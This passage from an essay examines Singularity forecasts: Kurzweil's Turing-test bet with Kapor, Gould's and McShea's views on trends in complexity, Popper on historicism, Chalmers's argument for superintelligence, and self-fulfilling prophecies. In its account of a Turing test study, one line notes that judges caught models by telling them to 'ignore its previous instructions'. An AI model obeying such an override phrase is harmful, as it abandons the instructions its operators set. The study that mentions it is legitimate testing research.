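Sandberg had this kind of emptiness in mind in 1998 when he likened the word "unknowable" to an appeal to God's will. Someone who explains an earthquake as God's will could explain a year without earthquakes the same way, and has no reason to study the rocks. Likewise, someone who calls the world after the Singularity unknowable can accept any outcome and has no reason to try to forecast it.

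This applies to only one of the claims that people make about the Singularity. They differ a good deal in what could refute them:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A computer will pass a demanding Turing test by the end of 2029 | No computer does |
| The Singularity will come in about 2045 | Ordinary people can still follow progress well after that date, though Kurzweil gives no measure of this |
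| AI that does its own research will set off an intelligence explosion | AI takes over the research and progress does not speed up |
| Superintelligence will come one day | Nothing, however long we wait |
| Nobody can know what comes after it | A successful forecast, which we could recognise only afterwards |

If someone correctly forecast the world after the Singularity, a defender of the unpredictability claim could say that the real Singularity had not happened yet.

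Events can confirm but never refute a claim with no date, such as the claim that superintelligence will come one day. Popper, who made refutability his test of science, did not count such claims as scientific. They may still be reasonable. Many serious astronomers believe that somebody will one day find life on another planet, which is a claim of the same form.

In a 2015 paper, Nordhaus tried to make the Singularity testable by working out what economic statistics should show if computers were about to set off runaway growth. For example, productivity growth should be accelerating, and a rising share of national income should be going to the owners of capital rather than to workers. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that the Singularity was not near. His data ended before today's AI, so they can't settle the question for 2026, but anyone can repeat the tests with newer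 data. Intelligent design has no similar statistic for checking whether a designer is about to act.

### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor most clearly shows his readiness to be proved wrong. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, set out their terms and arguments on Long Bets, a site for public wagers started by the Long Now Foundation. The prediction is: "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Press accounts of the bet differ, and O'Keefe describes it as a bet on whether a computer will show human-level consciousness. But Kurzweil wrote that the test is not a test of consciousness, because no objective test of consciousness is free of philosophical assumptions.

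The rules, in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, are much stricter than those of most Turing tests. Each man or his representative sits on a committee with a third person whom the two of them choose. The committee appoints three judges and three human contestants. Each judge spends two hours exchanging text messages with each of the three people and with the computer, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. All four contestants may lie about themselves. The computer must then meet two conditions:

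1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. The judges also rank the four contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

A computer that imitated humans perfectly could still fail. If each judge picked one of the four at random as the machine, any one judge would be wrong three times in four, and at least two of the three judges would be wrong 84 per cent of the time. The computer would meet the ranking condition at least half the time, but not always. The rules require at least three such trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer has to pass.

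Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience and never write down most of what they learn. He concluded that a machine that had read a whole library would be an idiot savant, and that a clever judge could expose it by asking about things only someone with a body and feelings would know. He also counted taking part in "the realm of the spiritual or transpersonal" among the marks of being human, which is odd given his later complaint about a religious impulse.

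The evidence so far has gone against his argument. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had people chat with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then decide which was the person. In earlier versions of this test, judges had correctly identified older models as programs more than nine times in ten. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, so they found it more convincing than the real people. Jones and Bergen first released that result in 2025. For the published version they added a fifteen-minute test, in which judges took the newer GPT-5 for the human 59 per cent of the time. They took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 17 per cent of the time.

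Questions about human experience, which Kapor had expected to expose the machine, were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces that a model can easily imitate such descriptions. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions.

These results do not win the bet for Kurzweil. The bet's two-hour interviews are eight times as long as the longer test and give a program many more chances to contradict itself. Kapor or his representative will sit on the committee and can insist on judges who know how to expose a language model. GPT-4.5 did well when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, but without that role it won only 36 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more to later work.

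In June 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test by fooling a third of the judges in five-minute chats. Someone who wanted only to protect his conclusion might have used this to claim he had won his bet, but Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reports that Kurzweil did not claim the money.

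The bet is a better test of Kurzweil's honesty than of the Singularity. He wrote in 2002 that no machine could pass a properly designed test by tricks simpler than human intelligence, and that once a machine reached the human level it would "necessarily soar past it". AI has not developed in that order. Systems that have refuted famous conjectures could still fail a two-hour chat, partly because they know too much. In Jones and Bergen's tests, judges who picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something were unusually likely to be right. A machine far cleverer than people would have to hide its ability for two hours for Kurzweil to win. If it failed, his forecast for that date would be wrong, but this would hardly refute his argument about superintelligence.

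Forecasters have leaned towards Kurzweil. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), they at one point gave an 85 per cent chance that an AI would pass the bet's test in time. Their middle estimate for when an AI would first pass a long Turing test, with well-informed judges trying to catch it, was 11 April 2029, less than nine months before the deadline.

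## Whether the argument needs a goal

Kapor's comparison with intelligent design fits Kurzweil's six epochs, because Kurzweil describes a universe with a destiny. But many people expect superintelligence without believing in such a destiny, and the charge of teleology would be far more serious if their arguments also depended on history having a goal. They can seem to, because they often start from a long rise in computing power or knowledge, which looks like progress towards something. Biologists have argued for decades about whether the rise of complex life is progress of this kind.

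### A rise that nothing aims at

Life began with something like bacteria and now includes people, so the most complex living things have become far more complex. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accepted this but denied that evolution favours complexity. In *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, he argued that life started next to a "left wall", the lowest complexity at which a living thing can still leave fossils. A lineage at the wall cannot get any simpler. If lineages change at random, some will drift away from the wall, and the maximum complexity of life will rise over time even though nothing favours complexity.

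Suppose a random walker starts at a wall and tosses a coin before each move, going one step away from the wall on heads and one step towards it on tails. At the wall, it can only step away. After n moves, its average distance from the wall is about √(2n/π) steps, which is 8 steps after 100 moves and 80 after 10,000. Away from the wall, moves in the two directions cancel out on average, so all of this distance comes from the forced steps at the wall. The walker takes about 8 of these in 100 moves, counting the first.

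If 1,000 walkers set out together, the farthest will usually be more than 300 steps away after 10,000 moves, but the walkers will still be most crowded near the wall. Gould thought the history of life looks like this. Bacteria are still the most common form of life, three and a half billion years after the oldest fossils. The usual series from jellyfish through fish and dinosaurs to people consists of distant relatives, each among the most complex animals of its time. The review *Approaches to Macroevolution* also credits Gould with the point that people who watch only the leading edge of a spreading group will see a trend even if there is no wall.

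Kurzweil's countdown chart follows the leading edge, the events that led to people and their machines, and omits, for instance, the many parasites that became simpler. He could reply that only the leading edge matters, since one superintelligence would be enough. *Evolution and Complexity* (Miconi 2008) discusses a similarly limited claim, the "arrow of complexity", that the most complex products of evolution tend to become more complex. This claim is compatible with Gould's walk.

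A random walk is less compatible with acceleration. Going ten times as far takes a hundred times as many moves, so the walk slows down unless the steps get longer or more frequent. The wall can help explain why complex creatures exist, but Kurzweil needs another reason for progress to speed up. His reason is that each stage makes tools for the next, which is a claim about causes and doesn't require a purpose either.

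### Passive and driven trends

Broderick (1997) summarised Gould's idea to an Internet mailing list in *Stephen Jay Gould and Progress*, the same year Broderick's book on the Singularity came out. The next day a reader replied, in *Re: Stephen Jay Gould and Progress* (1997), that brains have grown markedly over time. This is true, but the maximum brain size would also increase in a random walk. Evidence that something favours large brains has to come from animals other than those with the largest brains.

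The biologist Daniel McShea worked out how to do this. As *Evolutionary Trends* explains, he calls a trend passive if the forces on different lineages push in different directions, and driven if they push mostly in the same direction. There are three standard tests:

- **Minimum:** If the simplest members of a group also become more complex, the trend is probably driven. In a passive trend they stay near the wall.
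- **Ancestors and descendants:** In a driven trend, descendants are usually more complex than their ancestors. *Evolutionary Trends* warns that the ancestors must be well away from the wall, because a creature at the wall can hardly have simpler descendants.
- **Subgroups:** The wall gives the whole group a long tail on the complex side. A subgroup too far out for the wall to affect it should spread evenly in both directions if the trend is passive. If it has the same long tail, the trend is probably driven.

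The minimum complexity of life as a whole has hardly changed, which suggests a passive trend. When Gould wrote in 1994, the first two studies of single groups had also found no tendency towards complexity. McShea had studied mammal backbones, and George Boyajian the seams in ammonite shells.

Later work has been less favourable to Gould. Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, compared the backbones of 1,136 living mammal species by how many vertebrae each region has and how evenly the regions share them. They found strong evidence of a trend towards complexity, in which lineages that were already complex tended to become more so. Moya, Oliver and colleagues (2020), in *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria*, applied McShea's tests to 91 genomes. On one measure, descendants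 that were more complex than their ancestors outnumbered simpler ones by 36 to 2. But only four of the six measures rose along the family tree, and one fell. Neither genome size nor the number of genes showed a trend. Both teams also had to estimate what the ancestors were like from living species.

Even a slight bias matters in the long run. If the walker's coin comes up heads 51 per cent of the time, the walker's average distance after 100 moves is about 9 steps, compared with 8 for a fair coin. After 10,000 moves it is about 225 steps, compared with 80. But a biased coin has no more purpose than a fair one, and the bias may not even require natural selection. Li and colleagues describe the "zero-force evolutionary law", which holds that the parts of an organism tend to become different from one another if nothing keeps them alike. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon, who proposed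 the law, compare this to a new fence whose identical boards weather differently.

A trend can also be driven on one scale and passive on another, as *Evolutionary Trends* points out. Something may have favoured complex backbones in mammals while something else favoured simplicity in parasites, so that life as a whole only spread out from the lower limit on complexity. This is a difficulty for Kurzweil, who draws a single line from the first cells through mammals to computers. The line could look much the same even if different stretches of it had different causes.

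### Would intelligence evolve again?

Gould also believed that people exist only because of thousands of events that could have gone differently. If an asteroid had not struck the Earth 65 million years ago, dinosaurs would still be dominant and mammals would not matter much. If a small group of fishes had lacked fin bones strong enough to bear weight, vertebrates might never have lived on land.

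Gould had used the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris's early work on Canadian fossils to argue for the importance of chance, but Conway Morris came to nearly the opposite view. In his 2003 book *Life's Solution*, he collected cases of convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates both evolved eyes that work like cameras. Ants were farming fungus tens of millions of years before people began to farm, and clever behaviour appeared in apes, dolphins and crows. He concluded that only a limited number of ways of living work well, and that if our ancestors had died out, evolution would very probably have reached something like human intelligence by another route.

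Convergence is good evidence that eyes were likely to evolve, because they evolved many times. It is weaker evidence about the kind of intelligence that matters here, because only one species has ever built a computer. If Conway Morris is right, Kurzweil's first four epochs were a likely sequence. But a process can be likely to reach an outcome without aiming for it. Conway Morris, who is a Christian, thinks his findings fit well with a purpose in creation, though the evidence doesn't depend on that belief. Convergence also doesn't show how quickly each step should happen, so it can't support a claim that progress doubles every decade.

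### Trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, which also contains his argument about future knowledge, Popper objected to treating trends as laws. A law of nature applies wherever its conditions hold, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the circumstances behind it. Even a trend that has continued for thousands of years can change within a decade. Popper's example was population growth, whose rate peaked in the decade after his book came out.

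He also doubted that anyone could find a law of evolution by studying life on Earth, because its evolution is a single process. Similarly, someone who had only ever seen one caterpillar could not predict that it would become a butterfly, however carefully they watched it.

According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the growth of coal output, and he later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He thought coal output had been doubling about every ten years. If it had kept doubling at that rate from roughly 800 million tonnes in 1900, the world would have mined more than 3,000 billion tonnes in 2020, about three times its proven reserves, instead of the roughly 8 billion it did mine.

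Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is also a trend in Popper's sense. Kurzweil explains why it should continue, but his explanation depends on conditions such as growing demand for computers and new methods arriving when old ones run out. Fisher and Severini report that Snooks accused Kurzweil of historicism, Popper's name for the search for laws of history, though Snooks has his own model of long-run growth. Historicism is a different fault from teleology, since Adams could be wrong about coal without believing that the universe had a goal.

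### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher of mind, set out an argument for superintelligence that doesn't rely on historical trends. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, rebuilt Good's argument as a list of premises, so that opponents could say which one they reject. He used three terms. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. (The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the think tank IEET, complained that Chalmers had refused to define any of the three in a talk. The published paper does.) Every line of the argument carries the proviso "absent defeaters":

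1. Somebody will create AI before long.
2. If that happens, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ arrives, it will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. So superintelligence will come before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. He doesn't count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

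None of the premises is about a purpose in history, and Chalmers's support for them doesn't depend on one. One of his reasons for premise 1 is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers notes that anyone who thinks evolution needed supernatural intervention will reject this reasoning, so belief in intelligent design would weaken this case for AI.

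Gould's view of history would also weaken Chalmers's argument from evolution. If human intelligence took thousands of lucky accidents, its existence tells us little about how hard it is to produce. Any beings who ask the question will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however rarely it succeeds elsewhere. Chalmers's other reason, which avoids this problem, is that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Developers have not built AI by simulating the brain, but he also allowed for machine learning. Premise 1 looks much safer now than it did in 2010, when he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

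Premise 2 requires a method that people can improve to produce greater intelligence. Having children produces human intelligence, but Chalmers observes that better sex doesn't produce geniuses. Simulating a brain more exactly doesn't make it more intelligent either. But developers can usually improve a training method, so the premise is fairly secure for today's kind of AI.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains keep halving, the thesis is false and intelligence levels off, as it could in Good's version. Thorstad objects to growth assumptions of this kind. Some of the available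 estimates of returns to AI research are high enough to sustain growth, and others are too low.

Some people doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't need it to be, provided that some ability improves itself and also improves other abilities that people care about. Programming might be such an ability. But a machine could keep getting better at programming without getting better at making peace or judging what is worth doing, and Chalmers leaves open how closely these abilities are connected.

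The words "absent defeaters" make the argument depend on human aims. Chalmers assumes that people who can do something and want to do it enough will do it if circumstances are reasonably favourable. If nobody ever wanted to build superintelligence, all four lines of the argument could be true and it would still not arrive. He thought the most likely reason for it not to arrive was a lack of motivation or a decision to stop. The argument therefore needs a person or a machine to have a goal, but it doesn't need history to be directed towards one.

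### Goals that people have

Gould's random walk is a poor model of technology because engineers don't change a chip at random and accept whatever happens. They can also spot a promising design some distance away and go straight to it, which Chalmers calls "hill-leaping", whereas natural selection has to get there by small steps. In McShea's terms, progress in computing is driven, since nearly everyone in the industry pushes in the same direction.

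Some of these designers now aim at superintelligence. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that scientists and engineers at big technology companies were pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across many tasks, as "an entirely serious goal". In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond that, at superintelligence. Later that year Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs.

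Yudkowsky had such a goal much earlier. In Hanson's 1998 debate, he mentioned that his T-shirts said "Singularity 2005" and explained that this was a target date, not a prediction. "The Singularity is when we make it," he wrote. Yet in the same contribution he claimed that every intelligent species, including humanity, goes through a Singularity unless it dies out first. The target date was his own aim, and he later gave it up. The claim about all species gives history a fixed end, and he could not have had evidence for it, because nobody has observed another intelligent species.

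People's goals can make an event predictable even if history has no goal. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, and two astronauts landed in 1969. Anyone who knew the plan and the budget had good reason to expect a landing without supposing that history was heading for the Moon, and after 1972 no one landed there again for more than fifty years. But strong motivation alone is not enough to make success predictable. Alchemists tried for centuries to make gold from cheaper metals, and their methods never worked.

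Most of the progress on Kurzweil's computing curve came from people with goals other than superintelligence. Chip designers in the 1970s, for example, wanted next year's chip to beat a competitor's. The combined work of such people made later AI possible, much as commuters produce a traffic jam that none of them wants. Such an outcome can be quite predictable even if it was nobody's goal.

### When people act on a forecast

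The chip industry also shows how a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Moore's law began in 1965 as an observation about chips that companies had already made. By the 1990s the industry was publishing roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would need to stay on schedule. A company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had to keep to it too, so the forecast came true partly because companies used it as a plan.

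Sociologists call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the standard example, from the sociologist Robert Merton. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

Fisher and Severini think that believing artificial general intelligence is inevitable has a similar effect. A company that is sure somebody will build it may see little point in holding back and a great advantage in being first. If such AI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. Chalmers heard the same reasoning at West Point, the US military academy, when he discussed whether the US government might try to prevent superhuman AI because of the danger. The cadets and staff agreed that the government would not, because prevention would only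 make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

A bank run can happen just because people believe it will, but this race can't succeed through belief alone. Competitors can speed up the machine's development only if the machine is possible; otherwise they waste their money. Their confidence isn't evidence for Chalmers's premises, although it makes one of his defeaters, a lack of motivation, less likely.

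A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, and he knew that it could help cause the event or help prevent it. Marx predicted that workers would grow poorer until they overthrew capitalism. Merton pointed out that socialist preaching based on this prediction had helped to spread trade unions, which slowed the developments Marx expected.

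Jedlička applies this idea to AI. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by the expected approach of a technological singularity, possibly before the technology exists. The reaction has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest and delay alone don't count. His scenarios include one in which the reaction stops the technology altogether and another in which people ignore the warnings and the technological singularity follows.

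Jedlička's evidence comes from historical comparisons and some small recent protests. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, usually without lasting effect. More recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike partly over AI, and some protesters have gone on hunger strike. Jedlička accepts that such protests are still too small to halt AI, and that the timing and outcome of an upheaval are hard to predict. He doesn't say how large a change of course must be before it counts. If laboratories adopted Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss, observers could disagree about whether this was a social singularity or ordinary regulation.

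A forecast is hard to judge afterwards if people acted to stop it coming true. In the late 1990s, programmers repaired many systems that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about how great the danger had been. If governments banned superintelligence, Chalmers's argument would survive, because it makes an exception for defeaters and a ban is one. But his supporters could protect the argument from almost any evidence by blaming every delay on a defeater. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance what evidence would show that people had tried to build superintelligence and been unable to.

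### What the charge reaches

The charge of teleology most seriously weakens Kurzweil's sixth epoch and any claim that superintelligence will come whatever people do. If history were bound to reach a goal, neither a race nor a ban could change the result. The charge also weakens Yudkowsky's claim about every species. Kurzweil's use of biology is weak as well, because he presents the rise of complex life as evidence that technology will continue the same process, though the two may have quite different causes.

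In *The Coming Wave* (2023), the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman doesn't attribute a purpose to the universe, but Fisher and Severini argue that he turns technology into a single force with a fate of its own. The charge applies where he treats growth as something that technology simply does, but not where he explains it by demand, falling costs and what companies stand to gain.

Fisher and Severini use the word too loosely when they also call Vinge's position teleological. Vinge thought the Singularity was inevitable because competitors would not hold back. He may have been wrong about that, but competition is an ordinary cause, and governments could in principle limit it by agreement. Fisher and Severini also suspect teleology in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which relied on surveys of experts. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys'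 creators, so the sample may well have favoured people who expected AI to arrive early, whether or not they thought history had a purpose.

The charge does not apply to Good's argument, Chalmers's argument or Kurzweil's calculation for 2045. The unpredictability claim is hard to combine with a goal in history, because someone who knows where history is going cannot also say that nothing is knowable after the Singularity. Kurzweil avoids this contradiction only because he never took the claim as far as Vinge did.
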